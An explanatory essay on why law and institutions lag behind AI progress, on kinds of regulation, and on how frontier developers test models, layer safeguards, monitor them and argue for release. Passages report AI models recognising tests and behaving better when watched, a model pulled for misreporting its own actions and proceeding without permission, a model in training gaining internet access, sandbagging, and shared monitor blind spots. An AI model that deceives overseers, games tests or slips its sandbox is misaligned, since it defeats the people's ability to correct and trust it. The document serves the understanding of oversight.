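# Institutional adaptation to rapid AI progress: proportionate regulation and safety engineering inside developers

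## Why laws and institutions lag behind technology

Laws, regulators, courts and companies have difficulty adapting to AI mainly because its abilities change faster than they can adjust. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), a review of the evidence to which more than 100 experts contributed, points out that the best AI systems improve noticeably from month to month, while a major law typically takes years to draft, negotiate and put into practice. It reports that over about a year, the programming tasks AI agents could reliably finish grew from those that take a human programmer under ten minutes to those that take about half an hour.

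Lawmakers also have to decide before they know very much, because evidence about new risks arrives slowly. If they act early, they may entrench rules that don't work, and if they wait, they may leave people exposed to serious harm. Bengio and colleagues call this the "evidence dilemma." These problems also arose with older technologies, which is where most of the vocabulary for them comes from.

### The pacing problem and the Collingridge dilemma

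An institution is a lasting set of rules and resources through which people organise part of their common life. Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, take this definition from the sociologist Anthony Giddens, who considered institutions the most enduring features of social life. Driving on one side of the road is an institution, and so is the agency that licenses drivers. Institutions are useful because people can plan around rules they expect to still apply next year, but this durability also makes institutions slow to change.

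The pacing problem is the tendency of technology to change faster than the laws and institutions that govern it. Marchant, Allenby and Herkert (2011), in *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight*, give the example of the American limit on ozone in the air. Congress ordered the Environmental Protection Agency to update the limit periodically, but in the same statute it tied a set of clean-up requirements to the limit without allowing for changes. Once the agency updated the limit, enforcing the requirements as written would be absurd. Congress could have avoided this without foreseeing any new invention, as long as it expected scientists to keep learning.

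Marchant and colleagues also report that legislatures, agencies and courts have slowed in recent decades, which would widen the gap even if technology kept a steady pace. But according to a post on the Technology Liberation Front, a blog hostile to most technology regulation, the writer Larry Downes sees the slowness of law as closer to a benefit. The post predicts that societies will "muddle through" as they have before.

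Lack of knowledge also delays regulation. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology, argued in 1980 that people can steer a technology easily when it is young, but do not yet know enough about its harms to justify doing so. By the time they do, steering it has become slow and expensive. This problem is known as the Collingridge dilemma. For example, the chemist Arie Haagen-Smit traced Los Angeles smog to car exhaust in the 1950s, according to *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review. By then, many polluting cars were on the road, and many people and firms had an interest in keeping them there.

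Collingridge recommended decisions that people could reverse cheaply. Genus and Stirling list the features of technologies that worried him: long lead times, large units, heavy capital costs and dependence on specialised infrastructure. Frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models) has several of these features. A leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, and developers have announced hundreds of billions of dollars of investment in data centres.

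Still, societies have controlled technological risks better than Collingridge's dilemma suggests. Collingridge regarded nuclear power as the worst case, yet *Social Control of Technological Risks* counts it, even after Chernobyl, among the successes of risk control, along with civil aviation. A fairly small number of competent organisations run the plants, and engineers built several layers of protection into them. Regulators also caught up with ordinary pollution after starting late. But the article counts catching up as success only if the damage in the meantime is neither sudden nor irreversible. It also lists AI among the hard cases, which are broad and loosely defined technologies whose risks depend heavily on what people do with them.

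### How much of the lag is real

Some of the apparent lag isn't real, because existing law often covers new technology. Bennett Moses (2007), in *Recurring Dilemmas*, recalls how the American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes mocked a Vermont justice of the peace who felt unable to decide a case about a butter churn because he could find no law of churns. The justice could have applied general law. Likewise, traffic rules written before electric windows existed still apply to cars that have them. The same is probably true of much AI use. Fraud committed with a chatbot is still fraud, and AI companies must already obey tort law (which covers compensation for wrongful harm), contract law and criminal law.

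So the absence of an AI statute doesn't prove that there is a gap. Bennett Moses, a legal scholar, finds that new technology creates legal problems of four types:

- People may want a special law to ban, restrict or encourage the new activity.
- Existing rules may become unclear. In vitro fertilisation allowed one woman to supply the egg and another to carry the child, so a rule that gave custody to the "mother" no longer picked out one person.
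- Existing rules may cover too much or too little. American disability law, as it stood when she wrote, protected workers with a current impairment, but probably not a healthy worker whose genetic test predicted a disease.
- The reason behind a rule may have disappeared.

Better drafting would not remove all of this. Following the philosopher Friedrich Waismann, she argues that drafters cannot word a law to anticipate a change that nobody foresaw. She therefore puts less hope in "technology-neutral" statutes than in courts, agencies and law reform bodies that keep the whole system up to date.

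Her objection reduces the pacing problem but doesn't eliminate it. Existing law may give the victim of a harmful AI system a good claim in principle, but it is often hard to prove who should pay. Bengio and colleagues note that it can be hard to trace the harm to a particular design choice when the model's developer, the firm that built an application on it, the firm that deployed the application and the user all share responsibility.

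### The four stages of institutional lag

The complaint that "the law is too slow" covers several different delays. Institutional lag is the total time from when a hazard appears to when a response is enforced, and it has four stages.

| Stage | Begins when | Ends when |
|---|---|---|
| Recognition | The hazard first exists | A public authority acknowledges it |
| Decision | A public authority acknowledges the hazard | Lawmakers, an agency or a court adopt a response |
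| Commencement | They adopt the response | Its duties take legal effect |
| Enforcement | The duties take legal effect | An authority makes somebody comply |

**Recognition** takes longest when the harm arises in a new way. *Social Control of Technological Risks* treats this as a stronger predictor of delay than the novelty of the technology. A dominant expert can add to the delay. In the 1930s Robert Kehoe, the leading authority on lead in the environment, produced findings that led to a mistaken threshold for safe exposure. In AI, the people who know the most work for the developers. They know what data a model was trained on, what safety problems came up and how the model did on internal tests, and they leave much of this unpublished. They also have access to more capable models than the public does. Even they can miss a hazard, since models increasingly distinguish tests from real use.

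People can know about a hazard long before governments act on it. The Roman engineer Vitruvius already described the harm done by lead fumes, but it took until 1986 for leaded petrol to leave the American market and until 2000 for European governments to ban it, according to Environmental History's *Ethyl lead gas history*. People who depend on a product defend it, and advocates of control often fail in their first attempt or two. A general reason, given by the economist George Stigler, is that a few firms with a lot at stake have more incentive to influence the rules than many consumers with a little at stake each (summarised in Carvão, Adler and colleagues, 2026, *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals*). Governments that see AI as a strategic asset may also hesitate to burden their own developers if they think rival countries won't do the same.

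Lawmaking procedures are also slow. Thierer, in *Governing Emerging Technology in an Age of Policy Fragmentation and Disequilibrium*, argues that the US Congress delegates most policy problems to agencies that are themselves overwhelmed. Faster procedures exist, but they suit easy cases. For instance, a US agency can issue a "direct final rule" without the usual round of public comment, but it must withdraw the rule if it receives a single adverse comment, which an important AI rule would be very unlikely to avoid.

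The delay before a law's **commencement** is mostly deliberate. Lawmakers set a start date some way ahead so that firms can prepare and regulators can hire staff and write guidance, and firms that aren't ready may then ask for a postponement. This does little harm when a technology is stable, but with AI, the facts behind a rule can change before it takes effect. Some governments, for example, decide which models need stricter risk management by how much computing power was used to train them. Developers have since learned to get better results by letting a model compute for longer while it works on an answer, and a training threshold doesn't include that extra computation.

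**Enforcement** depends on people who can find violations and act on them. Overseeing a few nuclear plants is easier than overseeing a tool that millions of people use in different ways. The regulatory scholar Cary Coglianese thinks regulators need better technology but, most of all, people with the background to understand what they are regulating. Courts can fall behind too. *The New Pro Se* (2026), a study of people who represent themselves in American federal civil cases, points out that litigants can start using a cheap AI tool right away, while courts must first meet procurement requirements and ethics standards and address concerns about reliability. If AI helps people file more documents than courts can screen, cases of every kind could back up.

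When a judge applies existing law to a new technology, the rule is already in force, which avoids most of the delay in deciding on a new rule and bringing it into effect. But a judge usually can't do this until someone has been harmed and has sued.

### Kinds of rule

The length of the lag also depends on what kind of rule a government chooses. Imagine that it wants cars to have safe brakes.

A *prescriptive* rule specifies what a manufacturer must fit, such as a particular type of brake made from particular parts. Inspectors can check compliance easily, but the rule goes out of date when somebody invents a better brake. Carvão and colleagues warn that prescriptive rules for emerging technologies can freeze early assumptions into law.

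A *performance-based* rule sets a result, such as stopping from a certain speed within a certain distance, and lets the manufacturer decide how to achieve it. Such a rule stays useful for longer than one that prescribes a design, provided that someone can measure the result. This condition seriously limits the use of performance-based rules for AI, because computer scientists cannot yet give robust, quantified assurances that a system will avoid a specific harmful behaviour.

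*Management-based* regulation is useful when the regulator can't specify the right design or measure the right result. A vehicle manufacturer, for example, has to study how its brakes might fail, write a plan to prevent this, and follow the plan, and the regulator checks that it does. This fits Coglianese's advice that regulators should get managers to focus on the problems of their own technology and interrupt the causes of harm. A firm can revise its plan much faster than a legislature can revise a statute. But a firm can also write a good plan and barely follow it, and an inspector needs expertise to notice.

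*Liability* applies after harm has occurred. A manufacturer pays compensation if its bad brakes injure someone, and the prospect of paying gives it an incentive to be careful beforehand. This incentive is weaker when victims can't show who caused the harm.

Finally, *soft law* consists of standards, guidelines and codes of conduct without direct legal force, such as a brake standard from an engineering society. The law professor Gary Marchant defends it in the Carnegie Council's *Why Soft Law is the Best Way to Approach the Pacing Problem* (2021), because organisations can adopt it quickly, drop what fails and apply it across borders. But he and Carlos Ignacio Gutierrez collected 634 soft-law programmes for AI and found that about two-thirds had no public mechanism for making sure they delivered what they promised. Soft law works better when others press organisations to follow it. Top journals,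 for instance, won't publish stem cell research unless the researchers show that they followed agreed standards. If a company ignores an established industry principle, courts may hold it liable for the resulting harm and insurers may refuse to cover it.

Lawmakers can also give a binding rule an expiry date or a scheduled review. Marchant and colleagues include both among their remedies for the pacing problem, but acknowledge that lawmakers and agencies often renew expiring rules without reconsidering them carefully.

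### Three tests of proportionality

Any of these rules can be too heavy or too light. Proportionate regulation means rules whose burden matches the size and likelihood of the risk and goes no further than the aim requires. In practice this comes down to three tests:

1. Does the rule serve its aim?
2. Is there a lighter way to achieve the same aim?
3. Is the burden worth the gain?

Suppose a government ordered every company that releases a language model to check whether the model could help someone make a biological weapon. The order would work only if the checks could detect such a model. The government could probably make the rule less burdensome, with very little loss of safety, by exempting models that are plainly too weak to help anyone. For the remaining models, it would have to weigh the expense of hiring specialists and the delay in release against a small chance of an enormous harm.

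People will disagree about that last comparison because it requires estimates of likelihood and severity, which nobody knows well when a technology is new. The answers also go out of date: an exemption for small models makes sense until small models become capable, and then somebody has to notice and change it.

People disagree about who should do this adapting and how fast it must happen. Some would rely on courts and existing agencies to apply established law as cases arise. Others would rely on safety engineers inside AI developers, under rules that match the risk. A third group doesn't trust developers to judge their own models and wants outside examiners with the power to block a release. Still others doubt that any of these can move quickly enough at the current speed of AI progress, so they would slow that progress to let safety work keep up.

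## How safety engineering works inside an AI developer

If a government requires AI developers to manage their own risks, the result depends on how well they do it. Several began before any law required it, by adopting safety frameworks. A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which capabilities it tests for and which safeguards each level of capability requires. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, and by December 2025 twelve companies had one, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by the evaluation nonprofit METR. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, these frameworks became a foundation for AI laws in California, New York and the European Union.

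The frameworks differ, but the work follows roughly the same order. A developer identifies hazards, decides how capable a model must be before each hazard becomes serious, tests the model and chooses safeguards. It then judges the remaining risk, decides whether to release the model, monitors how people use it, and reports and learns from incidents.

### Hazards and thresholds

Developers start with threat models, which describe plausible routes from an AI model to serious harm. In one, someone with little training uses an AI model to complete the difficult steps of making a pathogen. METR found that developers' safety frameworks most often cover biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research. They include automated research because it could make all the other hazards arrive sooner.

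A capability threshold is the point at which a hazard calls for stronger protection. In OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a model reaches the "High" threshold for biological and chemical weapons if it gives a novice meaningfully more help in creating a known threat than the tools available in 2021. The fixed date matters because if OpenAI compared each model with the one before, each release might add too little to cross the threshold.

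OpenAI requires safeguards before it releases a "High" model. It also requires them during development for a "Critical" model, which could create an unprecedented kind of threat.

Other thresholds are harder to define. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) has one for automated AI research. A model crosses it if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if AI could plausibly have doubled the rate of AI progress. For example, if computing power and algorithms each normally improve threefold in a year, for a ninefold gain overall, doubling the rate would mean an 81-fold gain (9 × 9) in a year. Applying this second test requires estimating how fast progress would have been without AI's help, which nobody can observe directly. Anthropic revised the definition in April and again in July 2026, and acknowledged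 that it had been difficult to make workable.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version | 3.4 (July 2026) | 2 (April 2025) | 3.0 (September 2025) |
| Hazards with thresholds | Known and novel chemical or biological weapons; misaligned AI in high-stakes settings; automated research | Biological and chemical weapons; cyberattacks; AI self-improvement | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; automated AI research; misalignment |
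| What a threshold triggers | The company's own planned safeguards, plus a stronger standard it recommends for the whole industry | Safeguards before release (High) or during development (Critical) | Safeguards, and a review of the safety argument before release |

Because these lists differ, a model that was extremely good at manipulating voters could cross a threshold at Google DeepMind without crossing one at OpenAI or Anthropic. Google DeepMind has a threshold for mass manipulation, but Goldman and Kahn (2025) reported in *OpenAI updated its safety framework* that OpenAI stopped treating it as a critical risk in 2025. Anthropic's current table has no separate threshold for cyberattacks, although METR listed cyber operations among the threats that an earlier version covered.

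OpenAI keeps a second list for hazards it doesn't yet know how to measure. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, the list includes autonomous replication (a model copying itself and keeping itself running) and sandbagging (a model deliberately doing badly on a test).

### Testing the model

Once a developer has thresholds, it tests whether a model has reached them. Some tests are exams written by experts. Others are uplift trials, in which novices attempt part of a dangerous task with the model's help and testers measure how much that help improves their performance.

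Testers need to find the most that a model can do, since a malicious user may work hard to draw out its full abilities. They can easily underestimate a model. Anthropic (2026) admitted that in the first year under its policy, some of its tests had left out basic techniques, such as letting the model try a problem several times and keeping the best answer, though it thought the risk of having seriously underestimated its models was low.

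Anthropic also found that the most accurate tests changed too often to be specified in advance. In October 2024 it dropped the requirement to use prespecified tests and instead required its staff to argue, from the best evidence available at the time, that a model was well short of each threshold. In the same update it lengthened the interval between full rounds of testing from three months to six, because the shorter interval had forced teams to sacrifice quality for frequency. So the pacing problem exists inside companies too, even though a company can rewrite its policy in weeks.

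Test results are often unclear, and a developer needs a rule for what to do when they are. On 7 August 2026, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra, a model it was preparing for release, had reached the Critical level for cyberattacks. It applied its strictest security requirements to Astra while it kept testing. On 1 September, in *Path to Astra*, it concluded that the model did meet the threshold. With the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. If OpenAI had waited for a firm result, Astra would have spent more than three weeks under weaker protection.

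A harder problem is that a model may recognise when it is being tested. A bridge responds to an inspector's lorry just as it would to any identical lorry. The closest parallel is probably the Volkswagen diesel scandal of 2015, in which software in the cars detected emissions tests and cut pollution only during them. Volkswagen's engineers wrote that software deliberately, but an AI model can learn to distinguish tests from ordinary use without anybody intending it, and may then behave better in tests than in ordinary use.

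Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes. OpenAI has recommended that developers measure how often this happens and set a level at which it blocks further work, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. That would help, but it only catches recognition that testers can detect.

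### Why three safeguards may be worth little more than one

Because tests are unreliable, developers don't depend on any single safeguard. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI divides its safeguards into three kinds. Alignment makes a model less likely to attempt something harmful, security measures limit what it can reach, and monitoring detects what it does. For misuse by customers, Anthropic planned four layers in 2024:

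- controls on who gets which kind of access
- filters that check requests and answers as they happen
- slower and more thorough checks afterwards
- a rapid response when somebody finds a way past the rest

Engineers call this defence in depth. How much it helps depends on whether the layers fail for different reasons.

Suppose people make 10,000 attempts to misuse a model, and the developer has three safeguards: the model's training to refuse, a filter on its answers, and a monitor that can stop a conversation. Each misses 10% of attempts. If they fail independently, the model fails to refuse 1,000 attempts, the filter misses 100 of those, and the monitor misses 10 of those, or 0.1% of the original 10,000.

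Now suppose that the developer trained all three safeguards on similar examples, and that 1% of attempts are of a kind that none of the examples covered. Those 100 attempts get past all three. Each safeguard still misses 10% of attempts overall, so it must miss 900 of the other 9,900, or about 9.1%. If those misses are independent, about 7 more attempts get past all three. The total is about 107, more than ten times as many as before, although each safeguard's miss rate when tested alone is unchanged.

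| Attempts that defeat all three safeguards for the same reason | Total that get through, out of 10,000 |
|---|---|
| None | 10 |
| 1% | about 107 |
| 5% | about 501 |
| 10% | 1,000 |

As the overlap becomes complete, the combined miss rate approaches 10%, and the second and third safeguards add nothing.

Safeguards can fail together in older industries as well. In 1989 the tail engine of a United Airlines DC-10 broke apart over Iowa. The aircraft had three hydraulic systems so that the pilots could still steer if one or two failed, but all three ran through the tail and the accident disabled them together. AI safeguards may be especially prone to this because developers often use one AI model to monitor another. In its 2024 plan, Anthropic gave the example of using smaller and larger Claude models to monitor Claude, and models from the same family may have the same blind spots. OpenAI's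 monitoring begins with detectors that use a model's internal activity instead of its words. This should make the failures less similar, but OpenAI would have to measure by how much.

The example also leaves out that attackers can try again. At a miss rate of 0.1%, someone who made 1,000 independent attempts would have about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Developers therefore need to detect and block people who keep trying.

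A developer has to attack all its safeguards at once to find out how well they work together. Engineers call this red-teaming. Anthropic aimed to build an internal method at least as good at finding weaknesses in its biological and chemical weapons filters as all the outsiders in its bug bounty programme, who are paid for what they find. It reported in its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) that it reached this goal in October, about three months early. The bug bounty is a sensible benchmark, but a state-backed team could still be better at finding weaknesses than its participants.

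### Arguing that the remaining risk is acceptable

Some risk always remains, and somebody has to decide whether it is small enough. Other industries often make this decision using a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. After a fire on the Piper Alpha oil platform killed 167 people in 1988, Britain began to require offshore operators to submit a safety case to the regulator. Operators could previously satisfy inspectors by following detailed rules, but now they had to explain why their own platforms were safe.

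A safety case breaks a large claim into smaller ones until each rests on something that people can check. Anthropic's August report follows this pattern. Its section on misalignment, meaning AI that acts against its developer's intentions, has eight main claims. One is that severe misalignment that shows up across many situations, and that Anthropic doesn't know about, is "very unlikely". Four narrower claims support it:

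- Experience with earlier models makes such misalignment unlikely.
- Experiments with training methods designed to produce bad behaviour make it somewhat unlikely.
- The particular way that Anthropic trained these models makes it somewhat unlikely.
- The results of its alignment tests make it unlikely.

None of the four is enough to support the claim on its own. Together they can be enough, but only if they would be wrong for different reasons, as with the three safeguards. A model that recognised when it was being tested could undermine at least two of them, because Anthropic's confidence in its earlier models also depends partly on testing.

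The claims are also qualitative, whereas aviation regulators expect a designer to show that a catastrophic failure of a system will happen no more than about once in a billion flight hours. OpenAI published guidelines for safety cases in September 2026, but describes safety cases as something it is still building towards. It doesn't think developers can yet make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings new and complex behaviour. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the company's main framework, objects that it is very unclear how much assurance against misuse would be enough.

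Even in established industries, safety cases can become mere paperwork. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. The official review found that the people who prepared its safety case had assumed from the start that the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades. The engineer Nancy Leveson has similarly argued that people who have to show a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is, and that they should instead look for ways it could be dangerous. Anthropic promises to put significant effort into investigating the case for risk, but it also evaluates the findings itself.

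### Who decides on a release

At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee in charge of carrying out the policy, make the final judgement on the risk assessment and any plans that follow from it. If Anthropic wants to go ahead mainly because other companies' models create much of the danger anyway, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that can appoint directors, must also approve the report. At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group of senior staff makes recommendations, management decides, and a committee of the board oversees the process. Google DeepMind announced in 2025 that it would review a safety case before releasing a model that had reached one of its thresholds, and before some large-scale internal uses.

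OpenAI's newer guidelines would move the decision earlier, to before a major training run, according to *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* from the Chinese technology site IT之家. Several senior managers would review a safety case, and any one of them could veto the run. The managers in charge of the run would also be held accountable for the safety case in their performance reviews. Individual vetoes make it more likely that one person's doubt will stop a run, though all the reviewers work for the company that wants the model.

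The frameworks differ most in what happens when safeguards fall short. Under its framework, OpenAI will not release a High model until it has sufficiently reduced the risk. Anthropic used to make a similar promise, but in February 2026 it separated what it will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It argued that if one careful developer stopped while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace. It now promises to delay if it has a clear lead in developing highly capable models, or if there is strong evidence that all its relevant competitors can show that their own catastrophic risks are contained. Otherwise, it would "strongly consider" a pause.

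GovAI, a research organisation, thinks it is better on balance for a company to be honest about such limits than to retain commitments it won't follow. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objects that Anthropic broke promises people had relied on when making important decisions, and sees flexibility as the new policy's basic design principle. Anthropic found that fixed lists of controls became too rigid, which is an engineering reason for flexibility. But outsiders can check far more easily whether a company installed a listed control than whether it made a "strong argument". Judging whether developers keep to their frameworks under commercial pressure requires separate evidence about their conduct.

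Developers sometimes hold back a finished model. In autumn 2026 OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after its tests showed that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor about what it had and hadn't done, and that it went ahead with tasks without asking permission. Mowshowitz recounts in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called this a normal decision, because the model would not have been good for users. This was a fairly easy case because safety and commercial interest both favored cancelling the release.

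### Monitoring and learning from incidents

Some of the risk from an AI model arises before its release. *Managing frontier AI risk*, published by OpenAI in November 2026, describes three stages with different protections. During research, OpenAI keeps models in sandboxes, which are isolated computing environments. When staff start using a model, OpenAI tests the model's alignment and closely monitors its behaviour. After public release, OpenAI also has to deal with large-scale misuse.

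In August, OpenAI described how it monitors its models. Simple detectors run on every word or part of a word that a model produces. They pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators, which examine the model's actions and any available reasoning. OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of the system detecting a concern. If the alert involves a critical security boundary, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false. The monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the work it covers.

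A fast AI agent can do a lot in an hour. In its September guidelines, OpenAI recommended automatically pausing a training run if nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time. It has also built a central control that can quickly stop research models without relying on each team's own shutdown mechanism, as IT之家 reported in *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*.

OpenAI made many of these changes after a hack in July 2026 involving its own AI agents and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. It immediately stopped some research, paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks, isolated risky work from the internet more strictly, and extended its monitoring. On 20 September, a model in training still got limited access to the internet through a gap in the new restrictions. OpenAI then halted training and testing of its most capable models for 11 days. Its staff had learned from the first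 incident, but engineers can't find every weakness by fixing the ones that an accident exposes.

Reporting lets other developers learn too. OpenAI's *Safety Systems* publication list includes a framework for investigating and disclosing misaligned behaviour, together with six initial reports. Aviation goes further, because government investigators independent of the airline and the manufacturer examine crashes and publish their findings.

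### Accidents as failures of control

Leveson, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, offers a different way to think about such incidents. In *Engineering a Safer World* (2011), she argues that many modern accidents happen even though every part works as designed, whereas engineers have traditionally explained accidents as a chain of failures that begins when a part breaks. One of her examples is NASA's Mars Polar Lander, lost in 1999. The sensors on its legs probably produced a brief signal as the legs unfolded, as sensors of that type could be expected to do. The software probably registered the signal as a landing and, as its instructions required, shut down the engines while the craft was still well above the surface.

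Leveson therefore treats safety as a problem of control. A person or device must keep a process within safe limits, which requires the power to act, an accurate picture of the process, and feedback that keeps the picture up to date. The same applies at every level of an organisation. Operators control a machine, managers control the conditions in which operators work, and regulators control what managers may do. An accident means that control failed somewhere, and the investigator asks why the people involved thought their decisions were reasonable.

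This applies rather well to AI developers. Before July 2026, OpenAI concentrated its monitoring on the training runs and internal uses that it considered riskiest, and did not cover every run in which a model used tools. In Leveson's terms, managers were getting no feedback from part of the process they were supposed to control, and a better sandbox would not have revealed that gap.

Leveson's approach also complicates the popular advice that AI developers should run like nuclear plants or busy airports. David Robinson, who helped write OpenAI's framework before he left the company, wants them to adopt "layers of redundancy" and slow, careful planning, according to People Matters' *Former OpenAI safety employee warns company culture is failing to keep pace*. Redundancy protects against a broken part or one person's mistake, but it helps much less when everybody has the same mistaken idea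 of what the system will do. Robinson also complains that a culture of rushing from one launch to the next prevents enough care, which is closer to Leveson's view.

Other parts of traditional engineering don't carry over. The designer of a valve can specify what it should do in every operating condition, and an inspector can check the valve against that specification. Nobody can write a complete specification for a model that answers any question and operates other software. The model also learns its behaviour in training instead of being programmed line by line, so engineers usually can't find the rule that produced a bad action.

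That makes repairs and upgrades less predictable. An engineer who strengthens an aircraft's wing doesn't expect the radio to get worse, but GPT-6.1 Astra was less honest than the earlier version, which OpenAI had already tested and released. Evidence about one version may therefore be of little use in judging the next. New versions also come out before the old ones have much of a track record. Airlines fly the same type of aircraft for decades, while OpenAI had planned to release a successor to GPT-6 Astra within about a month.

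### The four layers of the White House Accord

If safety depends on control across a whole organisation, it matters who checks the engineers. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page voluntary agreement on this subject. Most of its wording appears in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). Each company agrees to four layers of "controls and audits":

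1. **Internal controls** monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. They must also ensure that models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways".
2. **An internal team** makes sure that the controls work as intended and that the company fixes any problems.
3. **An independent external auditor or evaluator** assesses whether the controls work as intended.
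4. **An independent committee of the board** oversees all this, receives reports from the people running the controls and from both sets of auditors, and makes sure that the company fixes what they find.

The accord creates no new regulatory requirements (Mascellino, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, 2026). Trump called the approach "self-policing", according to the law firm Crowell & Moring (*White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders*, 2026). But the signatories accepted that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" as the technology develops.

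Banks have long organised themselves in a similar way, under what the Institute of Internal Auditors calls the three lines model. In a bank that lends to businesses, the first line is the loan officers, who are responsible for the risks of the loans they make. The second line is a risk department, which sets limits on lending and challenges the officers' judgement. The third line is the internal auditors, who check whether the other two are doing their jobs and report to the board so that managers can't easily silence them. External auditors and government supervisors provide oversight from outside the bank.

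| White House Accord | Closest equivalent in a bank |
|---|---|
| Internal controls | First line, with some of the second line's work |
| Internal checking team | Third line, with some of the second line's work |
| External auditor or evaluator | External auditor |
| Independent board committee | Board audit or risk committee |
| No equivalent | Government supervisor |

The accord differs most from bank practice in its middle layers. It has no separate risk department to set limits for the people building the model. Its checking team must also make sure that the company fixes problems, whereas a bank's internal auditors normally leave repairs to managers to avoid auditing their own work. The accord requires the outside auditor and the board committee to be independent, but does not require this of the checking team.

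Outside auditing is the layer that could change most at Anthropic. The company's July policy already included a yearly outside review, but only of whether the company had followed its own procedures. Outsiders had to examine the substance of a risk report only if the report covered models past the automated-research threshold and its public version left out important information, or if the Long-Term Benefit Trust asked for a review. Under the accord, an outsider must assess whether the safeguards work. For now, the companies decide how demanding this assessment will be, because the accord names no common auditor or single testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* explains. The companies have agreed to meet and develop standards. Some developers have also begun to give outside evaluators continuing access to their staff and systems, which the accord doesn't require.

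The four layers can share a weakness. If the internal controls never record that a model reached a system it shouldn't have, the checking team has nothing to investigate, and the board committee will hear that nothing is wrong. An outside auditor who works only from the company's records will miss it too. A bank's supervisor can demand documents, send in its own examiners and order the bank to change, but under the accord an auditor needs the company's permission to run new tests.

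## The case for gradual adaptation under existing law

Two schools of thought hold that governments can manage AI without giving a new supervisor sweeping power over the companies that build it. One expects AI to change society over decades and wants governments to use that time to strengthen society's defences. The other trusts existing law and thinks hurried statutes would do more damage than delay. The two disagree about how much governments should do, though people often treat them as one position.

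### AI as normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, set out the first position in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, so "normal" doesn't mean unimportant. They expect AI's capabilities to keep increasing, and their argument is about how long a new capability takes to affect society.

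In the keynote *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), Narayanan divides this process into four stages. Researchers improve the models, and companies build them into products, such as agents that write software. People try the products and gradually learn to use them well. Finally, organisations and whole industries restructure around the technology. Narayanan thinks this last stage takes decades and has barely begun, even in software engineering.

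Electricity shows why adapting to a new technology can take so long. Factories used to have one large steam engine, which drove all the machines through gears and belts. When owners replaced the engine with an electric motor and changed nothing else, they gained little. The large gains came after they realised they could send power wherever they needed it and rearranged the factory around the production line. They also had to hire and train workers differently, and the whole process took about 40 years.

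Adoption is slower still where mistakes can do serious harm. Epic, an American health software company, made a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It did well in internal tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. The tool relied in part on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in testing it was partly copying the doctor's diagnosis. Developers spent over two decades on driverless cars because a car can't learn by crashing thousands of times, whereas Google DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess in a few hours by playing against itself.

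In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, from September 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that benefits and risks arise when people deploy AI, so employers, regulators and courts have many chances to intervene. If they are right, governments don't need to keep pace with every new model. They would also put most defences against misuse at the deployment stage. When a model writes a persuasive email, it usually lacks the context to distinguish a marketer from a fraudster. Email filters, safer browsers and staff training protect people from fraudulent emails whether a model or a person wrote them.

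Narayanan and Kapoor make a similar argument about AI that acts against its developer's intentions. A system has to do well at less important decisions before anyone trusts it with important ones. No one would let a shopping robot run a factory if it had stolen paperclips because its owner told it to hurry. The argument is less reassuring about a system that behaves well until it has power, though they regard such deception as an engineering problem that AI can help to solve.

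It also assumes that the danger starts with deployment. The OpenAI model that got access to the internet in September 2026 was still in training, so controls on customers' use could not have prevented that access.

### How quickly AI is spreading

How fast AI appears to be spreading depends heavily on what one counts. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but Narayanan and Kapoor point out that their use amounted to only 0.5% to 3.5% of work hours. An American Medical Association survey found that most doctors used AI, but that included transcribing dictated notes. About 12% of doctors asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before.

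Those figures are old for such a fast-moving technology. A more recent survey of 750 corporate executives, reported in the newsletter Best Practice AI (2026), found that over half of firms had invested in AI, with smaller firms behind. The executives also perceived larger productivity gains than the researchers could measure. But "invested" could mean anything from buying a few subscriptions to completely redesigning the business, so the survey is weak evidence of how much firms have adapted.

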